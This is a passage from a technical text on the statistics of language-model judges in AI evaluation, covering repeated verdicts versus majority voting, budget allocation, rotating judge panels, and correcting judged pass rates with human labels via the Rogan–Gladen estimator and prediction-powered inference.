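Freezing also discards information. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of language models as safety judges, found that some of them changed their preference between two answers even at temperature zero. It points out that tiny numerical differences can cause this only when the judge rates the two answers almost equally, so the change may reflect a close case. It recommends averaging repeated runs for such judges. Tamba recommends that evaluation software report how often the grader disagrees with itself, alongside the scores. With a frozen judge this figure is always zero, even if the judge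 was almost evenly split on the curt refusals.

Some direct evidence suggests that a steadier judge is not necessarily a better one. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. Yet the correlation between the judge's average score and the level each response was meant to show was about 0.88 at every temperature. The three levels were far apart, which made them easy to rank, and averaging five scores had already removed much of the noise. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured a small Qwen judge's instability on pairs of answers. On the harder test set, the measure was 0.379 at both temperature 0.1 and temperature 0.9, so the lower temperature did not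 reduce the instability.

### Averaging keeps the score, voting changes it

A tester can instead leave the judge random and call it several times on each output. The effect on the pass rate, p, depends on how the tester combines the verdicts. Each verdict on an output is a pass with probability g, so the average of several verdicts also has an expected value of g. Averaging therefore reduces the scatter around p without changing p. A majority vote pushes an output's pass probability towards 0 or 1.

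| Rule for the refund request | Polite refusal | Curt refusal | Unauthorised refund | Judged pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, or the average of several | 0.950 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.815 |
| Majority of five | 0.999 | 0.683 | 0.163 | 0.852 |
| Majority of a very large number | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 |

Wang makes the same distinction for the answers of the system under test. Of the usual ways to reduce noise, only averaging and fixing the seed preserve the expected score, while lowering the temperature and majority voting change it. Voting makes the judge's more likely verdict on an output even more likely, so it helps when that verdict is right and hurts when it is wrong.

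Judge A, with its independent mistakes, is the best case for voting. A vote of five wrongly rejects a good output if at least three of the calls do, which has probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

The vote cuts wrongful rejections of good outputs from 10% to about 0.9% and wrongful passes of bad outputs from 30% to about 16%, which raises Youden's J from 0.60 to 0.83. But the judged pass rate is now 0.80 × 0.991 + 0.20 × 0.163 = 0.826, which is 2.6 points above the true rate of 0.80. Before the vote, it was two points below. The pass rate is slightly less accurate even though the judge is much more accurate, because the two kinds of error no longer nearly cancel. With Judge B, a vote costs more but leaves the error rates unchanged, with wrongful rejections still at 10%.

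Yang and colleagues measured how much taking more votes helps with real judges. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers, the smallest Qwen judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If its errors had been independent, five votes should have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, because it was right less than half the time with one vote. Yang and colleagues got much better predictions from a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of error. Its predictions on LLMBar were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 when errors were assumed to be independent.

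Under the same model, voting would help little in the running example if the judge's errors were correlated. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs, and its errors have a correlation of 0.66 from call to call, the lowest that Yang and colleagues found. A vote of five would reduce wrongful rejections only to about 9.4%, because most of the errors come from outputs on which the judge is nearly always wrong.

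Other studies report larger gains, at least from the first few votes. Yagubyan estimates that an 11-vote majority cuts the wrong outcomes caused by noise in a 100-question comparison from about 14 to about 5. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had judges check whether agents' work met specific requirements. Voting helped more on coding tasks than on research reports, and most of the gain came from the early votes. The errors that remained were ones the judge made consistently.

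### Items, outputs and verdicts

Repeated verdicts cost money that a tester could spend on new outputs or new items. The variance split from the previous section shows which of these helps most. Suppose a test has n items, m outputs per item and k verdicts per output. Averaging over all of them gives a pass rate with variance

σ²(item)/n + σ²(generation)/(nm) + σ²(judge)/(nmk).

More verdicts reduce only the last term. More outputs reduce the last two, since each new output comes with a new verdict. More items reduce all three. For illustration, split the running example's variance of 0.1716 into 0.09 from items, 0.05 from generation and 0.0316 from the judge:

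| Design | System runs | Judge calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one output, one verdict | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 items, one output, five verdicts | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 items, five outputs, one verdict each | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.03 |
| 2,000 items, one output, one verdict | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.93 |

Collecting five verdicts per output lowers the standard error by a tenth of a point, and even an unlimited number would lower it only to 1.18. Doubling the number of items lowers it to 0.93 and takes less than half as many judge calls as collecting five verdicts per output.

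Extra verdicts become worthwhile when outputs are expensive. For a fixed budget, going from k to k + 1 verdicts per output lowers the standard error if a new item with its output costs more than k(k + 1) × (0.09 + 0.05)/0.0316 times as much as a verdict. A second verdict is worth buying when an output costs more than about nine times as much as a verdict, and a fifth when it costs more than about 89 times as much. Long agent runs can be that expensive. If a run costs $10 and a verdict 10 cents, then $10,100 buys either 1,000 outputs with one verdict each, for a standard error of 1.31 points, or 962 outputs with five verdicts each, for a slightly lower 1.23. The gain would be even smaller for a judge with more repeatable errors, because the judge term would be smaller.

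Repeated runs are more valuable for comparing two systems than for measuring one system's pass rate, because both systems can answer the same items. An item that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts one system's score from the other's on each item. If it cancels completely, the standard error of the difference with 1,000 items, one output per item and one verdict per output is 1.28 points, compared with 1.85 if the two systems had answered different items. Collecting five verdicts per output reduces the 1.28 points to 1.06, while generating five outputs per item, each with one verdict, reduces them to 0.57.

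Wang measured how far question difficulty cancels in paired comparisons, using public results from many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. Generation noise was typically larger than item noise. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error due to the choice of questions was usually less than half of that due to generation. For two versions of a model in training, tested on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about one sixth. At that ratio, averaging 36 answers per question instead of using one would let a tester detect a difference about a quarter as large.

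The gain is large even on a small benchmark such as HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them and the tester ignores that they answered the same problems, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results by problem or averaging many answers to each problem reduces this to 8 points when done alone. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

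Wang also compared temperatures for the systems under test. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, generation noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature had moved variance from generation to items, and freezing a judge does something similar.

All of Wang's benchmarks check answers for correctness automatically, so the measurements contain no judge noise. A language-model judge would add its own noise to the generation noise, and sampling fresh outputs would average out both.

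### More calls for uncertain cases

Giving every output the same number of verdicts can be wasteful, because an output that the judge passes on 98% of calls needs few of them, while one that it passes on half needs many. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget*, treat dividing the calls as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player divides a limited number of tries among several options. Their algorithm first calls the judge equally often on every output to estimate how much its scores vary, then uses the remaining calls on the outputs whose scores vary most. The worst error across all outputs is roughly √(Σσᵢ²/B), where σᵢ² is the variance of the judge's scores on output i and B is the total number of calls.

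Suppose a tester has 1,000 judge calls to spread over 100 outputs. The judge passes each of 90 outputs with probability 0.98 and each of the other 10 with probability 0.50. With ten calls for each output, the standard error of a borderline output's average verdict is 0.16. Allocating calls in proportion to variance gives each borderline output about 59 calls and each clear one about 5, which makes the standard error 0.065 for every output. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, the algorithm also gave a much smaller worst-case error than equal allocation.

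This is valuable if the score of each output matters, such as when a tester is choosing which answers to use as training data. It improves the estimate of an overall pass rate much less. In the example, the best allocation for the pass rate would lower its standard error only from 1.58 to 1.54 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just 100 outputs. The tester also has to average the verdicts within each output before averaging across outputs. Under the variance-based allocation, more than half of the 1,000 verdicts concern the ten borderline cases, so the share of all verdicts that are passes would be about 0.70 instead of the correct 0.93.

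In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues extend the problem to several judges with different prices and noise levels. Their estimator weights each score in inverse proportion to its variance. This weighting is right if the judges would give the same score on average. Otherwise, a judge that is consistently too lenient could receive the most weight because its scores vary the least.

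Another option is to send uncertain cases to a different kind of grader. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, three models judged each case independently, and a fourth decided the cases on which they disagreed. This saves calls, but if all three make the same mistake, the case never reaches the fourth. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a system that searches the web when the judge is uncertain and passes the case to a human if the search does not help. It uses human-labelled examples to set the threshold for uncertainty, so that the error rate among the judge's remaining verdicts stays below a chosen limit with high confidence. The guarantee also covers confident mistakes, because the labels reveal them too. A tester who wants a pass rate still has to include the human verdicts, because the cases sent to humans are unlikely to be typical.

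### Rotating several judges

Repeated calls to one judge cannot correct that judge's strictness. *CyclicJudge*, by Zhu and colleagues, deals with this by sharing the work among a panel. Its model of a score has five parts:

score = μ + item effect + generation effect + γ + residual.

Here μ is the average score the whole panel would give the system, and γ is the judge's offset, or how much more lenient or strict it is than the panel average. The offsets sum to zero across the panel by definition. The residual is the same mixture of judge noise and particular reactions as in the previous section.

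Suppose the panel has T judges and the tester picks K of them at random to grade every answer. The first three terms of the score's variance have the same form as before, with K judges in place of k verdicts. The fourth comes from the choice of judges. Let σ²(γ) be the average squared offset, which is also the variance of one randomly chosen judge's offset. Because all T offsets sum to zero, picking a lenient judge makes the next one slightly more likely to be strict, and the covariance between the two is −σ²(γ)/(T − 1). The average of K offsets therefore has variance

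[K·σ²(γ) − K(K − 1)·σ²(γ)/(T − 1)]/K² = σ²(γ)/K × (T − K)/(T − 1).

The whole formula is then

σ²(item)/n + σ²(generation)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + σ²(γ)/K × (T − K)/(T − 1).

The last term does not depend on the number of items, so adding items to the test does not reduce it. It falls only as K grows, and reaches zero when the whole panel takes part.

Zhu and colleagues compare three ways to spend B judge calls per item. All the judges can grade each answer, which cancels the offsets but leaves money for only B/T answers. One randomly chosen judge can grade each of B answers, which gives more answers but adds the offsets as noise. Or the judges can take turns, so that each grades the same number of answers. Rotation cancels the offsets and still allows B answers. Leaving out the item term, which is the same for all three, the variances are

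- all judges on each answer: [T·σ²(generation) + σ²(residual)]/(nB)
- a random judge for each answer: [σ²(generation) + σ²(γ) + σ²(residual)]/(nB)
- rotation: [σ²(generation) + σ²(residual)]/(nB).

Rotation is never worse than the other two. In the paper's MT-Bench data, described in the previous section, the offset variance was 0.95 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the generation and residual variances given there, the formulas yield the following for 80 questions and five judge calls per question:

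| Allocation | Qwen 2.5 7B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for the whole test | 0.951 | 0.429 |
| All five judges on each answer | 0.0070 | 0.0021 |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.0067 | 0.0031 |
| Rotation | 0.0044 | 0.0021 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from using more than one judge. Rotating the judges cuts the remaining variance by about a third compared with assigning them at random. For Claude, rotation and using all five judges on each answer perform equally well, because Claude's estimated generation variance was zero and extra answers didn't help.

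Rankings show the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues drew 5,000 subsamples of the data and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice. With five calls per question, they differed in 51% of subsamples with a single judge, 33% with random assignment, 27% with all five judges on each answer and 20% with rotation. With 50 calls per question, they differed in only 0.2% of subsamples with rotation, but still in about half with a single judge. The remaining errors at small budgets are unsurprising because the panel's average scores for the top two models were 8.75 and 8.72.

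The rankings changed because the judges were stricter with some models than with others. Equal strictness would have lowered every score without changing the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Claude each scored Qwen more than a point below the panel average. GPT-5.2 ranked itself first, and Qwen tied itself for first although the panel put it last. On MindEval, a test of conversations about mental health, four of the five judges agreed on the order of all five models, and a single judge disagreed with the panel on the winner in only about 20% of subsamples.

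Rotation also works for a pass rate with one verdict per output. Suppose five judges would pass 70%, 74%, 78%, 82% and 86% of a system's outputs. If a tester picks one judge at random, the result is typically 5.7 points from the panel average of 78%, however many outputs the test has. If 1,000 outputs are instead split randomly among the judges, 200 each, the result estimates the panel average with a standard error of 1.3 points, for the same number of calls. If the true pass rate is 80%, the estimate is still two points too low on average.

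### Errors that the panel shares

Rotation is meant to estimate the panel's average score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this average includes any bias the judges all share. In their experiment, a fifth of each model's reference score also comes from its own verdicts on itself.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that juries from mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judges with human voters on 23 pairs of systems where the human preference was reasonably clear. A majority vote of five models failed to recover that preference on three pairs at any sample size tested. Two of the five models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each missed only one pair, so the panel did worse than its two best members.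 GPT-6 Luna missed 16. The study attributes the limit to bias in the judges, which more verdicts from them cannot fix. Noise was a smaller problem, since Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to find the human preference on 22 of the pairs, whereas human voters needed 50 or more on eight.

The Dawid–Skene model (1979) combines unreliable graders by estimating each one's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. It assumes that, for any given correct answer, graders make errors independently of one another. If all the judges favor long answers, this assumption fails, and the model can count agreement caused by their shared preference as evidence of accuracy. *CARE* (2026) adds hidden factors such as verbosity or formality to the model, so that it can attribute some of the judges' agreement to them rather than to quality.

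*CARE* and similar methods must identify which shared factor is quality, and *VoirDire* (2026) proves that the judges' verdicts alone cannot settle this. *VoirDire* makes paired changes to the outputs that should not affect their quality, such as changes to formatting, and checks which scores move. It then gives less weight to judges and patterns of agreement that respond to these changes. This improved accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points over other ways of combining judges on pass-or-fail and preference tasks, but it can only correct for features that the tester thought to vary. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) instead uses a small set of labelled examples to find which additional judges would correct the current panel's mistakes on a particular kind of task. In some cases one specialised checker made several language-model judges redundant, and in others the full panel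 was worth its cost.

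## The case for correcting verdicts with human labels

More verdicts from the same judges cannot remove a mistake that all the judges make, but human graders can reveal it. People who favour correction argue that a reader who sees "78% of answers passed" wants to know how many answers were good, not how many the judge approved. A tester should therefore treat the judge like an imperfect medical test, by measuring its error rates on outputs that humans have also graded and using them to estimate the true pass rate.

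Epidemiologists have long faced this problem. Suppose 1% of a population has a disease, and a test for it has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70. Ill people who test positive make up 0.9% of the population, and healthy people who test positive make up 29.7%, so 30.6% test positive for a disease that 1% have. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) called the share of positive results a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and published an adjustment.

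### Working back to the true pass rate

The judged pass rate is p = J·θ + (1 − q0), where J is Youden's J, or q0 + q1 − 1. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

The numerator subtracts 1 − q0, the pass rate the judge would report if every output were bad. The judge's pass rate changes only J times as much as the true pass rate, so the formula then divides by J.

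In the running example, the judge passes 780 of 1,000 test outputs. Suppose humans pass 150 of the 200 outputs in the calibration set and fail 50. The judge passes 135 of the 150 good outputs and fails 35 of the 50 bad ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.90 and its estimated specificity is 0.70. The corrected pass rate is (0.78 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.80. At that rate, a random sample of 200 outputs would contain 40 failures on average, slightly fewer than the 50 in this calibration set.

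The formula is undefined for an uninformative judge, whose J is zero. Rogan and Gladen argued that such a procedure is not a test. The formula can also produce impossible results. With these error rates, an observed score below 0.30 gives a negative pass rate, which Lee and colleagues set to 0, and a score above 0.90 gives a pass rate above 1, which they set to 1.

### How wide the corrected interval is

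The corrected rate depends on three estimates, each with its own sampling error. Lee and colleagues combine these errors using the delta method, which is based on how far the result moves when each input changes slightly. An error of one point in the judged pass rate moves the corrected rate by 1/J points, or 1.67 in the example. An error of one point in the specificity moves it by (1 − θ)/J, or 0.33 points, and an error of one point in the sensitivity moves it by θ/J, or 1.33 points. Sensitivity matters more than specificity here because most of the outputs are good.

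The test set and the calibration set are independent samples, so the variances add up once each has been multiplied by the square of its effect:

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1]/J².

Here n is the number of test outputs, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration set.

| Source of error | Calculation | Contribution before dividing by J² |
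|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.78 × 0.22/1,000 | 0.000172 |
| Specificity estimate | 0.20² × 0.70 × 0.30/50 | 0.000168 |
| Sensitivity estimate | 0.80² × 0.90 × 0.10/150 | 0.000384 |
| Total | | 0.000724 |

Dividing the total by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00201 and a standard error of 4.5 points. The simple 95% interval is 0.80 plus or minus 8.8 points, compared with 2.6 points for the uncorrected 0.78. If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margin would be 4.3 points, and the rest comes from estimating them. With unlimited judge verdicts, the first row of the table would be zero, but the margin would only fall to 7.7 points. Beyond a certain size, a larger judge-graded test barely narrows the margin for the corrected rate, and the tester needs more human labels or a better judge.

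Dividing by J² widens the margin of error when the judge is poor. The lenient judge from an earlier section, with sensitivity 0.98 and specificity 0.30, has a J of 0.28. With the same two samples, it would give a margin of 12.6 points, even though its raw pass rate of 0.924 has the smaller sampling error.

Correction does not always bring the estimate closer to the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a 2003 epidemiological analysis that found the same risk. In the running example, the raw score has a bias of two points and a standard error of 1.3, so its typical error (the root mean square) is 2.4 points, compared with 4.5 for the corrected rate. The raw score does well here only because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. For the weaker system with a true rate of 0.50, the raw score is typically off by 10 points and the corrected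 one by about 5, if the calibration set has 100 good and 100 bad outputs. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which case applies, and only the corrected interval is reliable in both.

The simple interval needs adjusting when samples are small. If a judge correctly fails all ten bad outputs in a calibration set, its estimated specificity is 1 and the second row of the table becomes zero, as if there were no uncertainty about the specificity. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval from veterinary statistics. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, so ten out of ten becomes eleven out of twelve. For a 95% interval, it also adds about two of each to the test verdicts and shifts the centre slightly. The adjustment makes almost no difference in the running example, where the samples are larger. The simple interval is 0.712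 to 0.888, and the adjusted one is 0.710 to 0.891.

No adjustment can fix the verdicts of a judge whose J might be zero. Fiedler had two models judge answers to exam-style questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had an estimated J of 0.09 on biology answers written by Gemma 3 12B, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. On Gemma's mathematics answers, the judge's J was 0.40. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval before any corrected score, and being more cautious about every estimate when J is low.

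### Choosing which outputs humans label

The variance formula also shows which human labels are most useful. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of bad to good calibration outputs of about

m0/m1 = (1/p − 1)·√κ, where κ = (1 − q0)/(1 − q1).

κ is the judge's error rate on bad outputs divided by its error rate on good ones. Since the tester doesn't know it in advance, the procedure begins with a small pilot, for example ten outputs of each kind, and uses the estimated ratio to divide the rest of the labelling budget. In the running example κ is 3, so the rule asks for 66 bad outputs and 134 good ones. The margin is then 8.8 points, compared with 9.4 for an equal split. The example's 50 and 150 do just as well, because the rule is an approximation for judges with low error rates and the exact optimum lies between the two, at about 55 and 145.

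Nobody knows which outputs are bad until a human has graded them, and using the judge's verdicts to choose which ones to grade can ruin the correction. Suppose the tester sends humans 100 outputs that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. About 92 of the first group and 36 of the second will be good. The judge passed 92 of these 128 good outputs, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.72 instead of 0.90. It failed 64 of the 72 bad ones, so its specificity appears to be 0.89 instead of 0.70. Correcting with these two estimates gives a pass rate of 110%.

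The distortion arises because the judge failed 22% of the test outputs but half of the labelled ones. A tester can remove it by weighting each labelled output by how common its verdict is in the test. The tester can also label outputs at random until they have enough bad ones, though they will label some more good ones than they need.

### Simulations and Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues tested their interval in the simulation described in the first section, adding 200 calibration outputs, half of them good. The adjusted interval contained the true pass rate close to 95% of the time at all 21 rates simulated. Their rule for dividing the labels also gave shorter intervals than an equal split. These simulations draw the judge's errors from the same model that the formula assumes, so they check the formula's arithmetic but don't test its assumptions.

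Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real verdicts using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered a prompt better. A "pass" means that the voter preferred the target model, so the true pass rate is that model's win rate. They took six models and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs of answers. They then split the human votes at random 100 times, using 10% for calibration and 90% as the test. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

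Intervals that wide make it hard to rank models. The true win rates ran from 0.209 for LLaMA-13B to 0.850 for GPT-4, and several neighbours were only about six points apart. Lee and colleagues counted how often each method recovered the exact human ranking of all six models:

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
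| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Correcting the verdicts helped with the two judges whose raw scores usually gave the wrong order. GPT-4.1's raw scores already gave the right order in most splits, and correction mainly added noise from the small calibration set. Correction helped with GPT-4.1 too once the calibration set was four times as large.

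The method extends to grades with more than two levels. A table called a confusion matrix replaces the two error rates. It lists the probability of each judge grade for each human grade, and inverting it replaces dividing by J. In a simulation with six grades for conference papers, the judge put too many papers in the middle grades. It gave "weak accept" to 312 papers out of 1,000 when the true number was 250, and the correction brought this down to 265. "Weak reject" improved less. The true number was 300, the judge gave 322, and the correction gave 280. Six grades require thirty error probabilities instead of two, so each is estimated from few human labels.

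### Starting from the human labels

The Rogan–Gladen method uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. But if the calibration set is a random sample of the system's outputs, the labels can also be used to estimate the true pass rate directly. In the example, humans passed 150 of 200 outputs, so this estimate is 75%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from it. The judge passed 135 of the good calibration outputs and 15 of the bad ones, so it passed 75% of the calibration set, but it passed 78% of the test set. Since the same judge graded both, the difference suggests that the calibration set happened to contain slightly worse outputs than usual. PPI therefore raises the human figure by the three points, from 0.75 to 0.78. The general formula is

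θ̂ = ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂cal),

where ȳ is the share of calibration outputs that humans passed, p̂ and p̂cal are the shares that the judge passed in the test and calibration sets, and λ is 1. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's two shares are equal on average and their difference only corrects for luck in the sample.

A noisy judge can still make the estimate less precise. If the judge's verdicts have little to do with quality, a gap between its two shares is mostly noise, and PPI adds all of it to the human figure. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore multiplies the gap by a weight λ, which is estimated from the data. At λ = 0 the method ignores the judge, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. Between these values, a more informative judge gets more weight.

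For pass-or-fail grading, the best value is

λ = n/(n + m) × [P(good | judge passes) − P(good | judge fails)],

where m is the size of the calibration set. Humans passed 135 of the 150 calibration outputs that the judge passed, or 90%, and 15 of the 50 that it failed, or 30%. (The 90% matches the sensitivity only because the calibration set contains exactly 75% good outputs.) A judge's pass therefore raises the chance that an output is good by 60 points, and λ is 1,000/1,200 × 0.60 = 0.50. PPI++ moves the human figure by half of the three-point difference, to 0.765.

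The variance is λ²·p(1 − p)/n + Var(Y − λV)/m, where Y is the human label and V is the judge's verdict, both 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The second term comes from the variation in the human labels that the judge's verdicts do not explain. With λ = 0.50, this term is 0.1219/200 and the total variance is 0.000652, which gives a margin of 5.0 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) | Margin with 160 good and 40 bad calibration outputs |
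|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.800 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| PPI | 0.780 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| PPI++ | 0.765 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

All three intervals contain the true rate of 0.80. The Rogan–Gladen estimate equals it exactly because the example's estimated error rates happen to equal the true ones, while the other two estimates also depend on a set of human labels that happens to be unrepresentative. Over many calibration sets, PPI++ would come closest on average. Without the tuning in PPI++, PPI does no better than the 200 human labels alone.

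*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order is general. For pass-or-fail grading in large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and a well-tuned PPI++ is more precise than PPI. No estimator of the usual kind can be more precise than PPI++ without further assumptions. Chen and colleagues also reach this optimum by replacing each verdict with the probability that an output with that verdict is good. In the example, each pass counts as 0.90 and each fail as 0.30. The 1,200 outputs contain 930 passes and 270 fails, which gives (837 + 81)/1,200 = 0.765, the same estimate as PPI++.

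In their simulations, humans labelled between 1% and 10% of 2,000 outputs, and PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge was right only 60% of the time on both good and bad outputs, so that J was 0.20, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. When outputs are scored on a scale, a step from 4 to 5 may mean more than a step from 1 to 2. For these scores, fitting a flexible curve from judge scores to human scores gave narrower intervals than using the single factor λ.

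Chen and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models and using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46. With 10% of the votes as labels and a nominal coverage of 90%, the actual coverage of the uncorrected intervals ranged from nearly 100% to zero. The PPI++ intervals had about the right coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate but were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to reveal much about which model is better. The PPI++ intervals were no narrower than those the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would have given alone, so the verdicts of such weak judges added little.

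This does not settle the choice in favour of PPI++, because its guarantee requires the calibration outputs to be a random sample from the same source as the test outputs. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it stays valid when the two sets contain different shares of good outputs, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

### Judge noise in the corrected interval

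If each output in both sets gets one fresh verdict, all these intervals already include the judge's variation from call to call. Sensitivity is then the chance that a random call passes a random good output, so the estimate of 135 out of 150 reflects random variation in both the outputs and the calls. Judge A, which makes random mistakes, and Judge B, which repeats its mistakes, have the same error rates, so they get the same corrected interval.

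The interval does not measure how much the raw score would change with another judge or prompt, but this matters less for a corrected score than for an uncorrected one. A different judge has different error rates, but once the tester has measured them on human-graded outputs, the corrected score estimates the same θ. The choice of judge then mainly affects the width of the interval.

Calibration must use the same grading procedure as the test. Suppose Judge A grades each test output once, but the tester wants the best verdicts on the human-labelled outputs and takes a majority of five calls there. The calibration set then gives the five-vote judge's sensitivity of 0.991 and specificity of 0.837. Applied to the single-call score of 0.78, these give a corrected rate of 0.617/0.828 = 0.745, which is more than five points too low. If the test uses five votes and calibration uses one call, the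 judged rate of 0.826 becomes a corrected rate of 0.876. PPI has the same problem, because it needs the share of outputs the judge passes to be equal, on average, in the calibration set and the test.

If the tester averages the calls instead of taking a vote, using a different number of calls in the two sets causes no bias, because averaging leaves the expected verdict unchanged. But the variance differs between the sets, and the formulas above no longer apply. A simple solution is the item-level bootstrap from an earlier section. Fiedler uses it throughout, resampling the test items and the calibration items separately.

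Correction also changes the value of voting. With five votes from Judge A, the raw pass rate was still 2.6 points too high. If the tester uses five votes in both sets and then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula, this bias disappears and the higher J cuts the margin from 8.8 points to 4.0. Voting still doesn't help with Judge B.

### When the human labels are uncertain

A critic can object that the correction replaces an unreliable model judge with unreliable human graders. The formulas treat each human label as the truth, and Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the human graders agree or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements.

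Careless labeling mistakes are enough to bias the corrected rate. Suppose humans mislabel 5% of the good outputs and 5% of the bad ones, independently of the judge. They will then pass 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77% of the system's outputs. The judge's specificity will appear to be 0.60 instead of 0.70, because 4 points of the 23% that humans fail are actually good outputs. Both Rogan–Gladen and PPI then give a corrected rate of 0.77 on average, instead of the true 0.80. The interval doesn't account for this three-point error, and more labels of the same quality only narrow it around the wrong value.

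In other cases, there is no single right label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies outputs for which a grader could reasonably defend more than one rating. Most rating tasks use forced choice, so a grader who finds both "pass" and "fail" reasonable still has to pick one. People and language models can differ in how they make that choice, even when they interpret the output the same way.

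The support agent's curt refusals make up 20% of its answers to the refund request. Suppose 30% of human graders think only a pass is reasonable, 30% think only a fail is, and 40% would accept either. If three quarters of the undecided graders choose "fail", the forced-choice labels are 40% passes and 60% fails, so the majority label is "fail". A judge that is equally undecided but leans towards "pass" then looks wrong on every curt refusal, although 70% of the graders would accept a pass.

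The true pass rate, θ, depends on how the tester handles these cases. Everyone passes the polite refusals, which make up 70% of the answers, and everyone fails the unauthorised refunds. θ is 0.70 if an answer counts as good when most graders choose "pass", and 0.90 if it counts as good when most graders consider a pass reasonable. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen grader passes a randomly chosen answer, it is 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.78. A confidence interval around any of these figures does not account for uncertainty about which definition to use.

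Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking graders for a "response set" of all the ratings they consider reasonable. In their experiments with 11 real rating tasks and 8 commercial language models, choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice labels sometimes led to one that performed up to 30% worse than the judge chosen by agreement with response sets. An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that forced-choice labels are not enough to reconstruct the response sets, even if graders never make careless mistakes, unless the task offers undecided graders an option such as "maybe". It also warns that PPI has the same problem because it usually treats one human rating per output as the correct one.

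How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to estimate. If it is the chance that a random grader would pass a random answer, one rating per output from a randomly chosen grader is enough. The human label then comes from a composed process, as the judge's verdict does, and the ordinary variance formula already includes disagreement among graders. Spending the budget on more outputs is better than asking several people about each one, for the same reason that new outputs are better than repeated verdicts.

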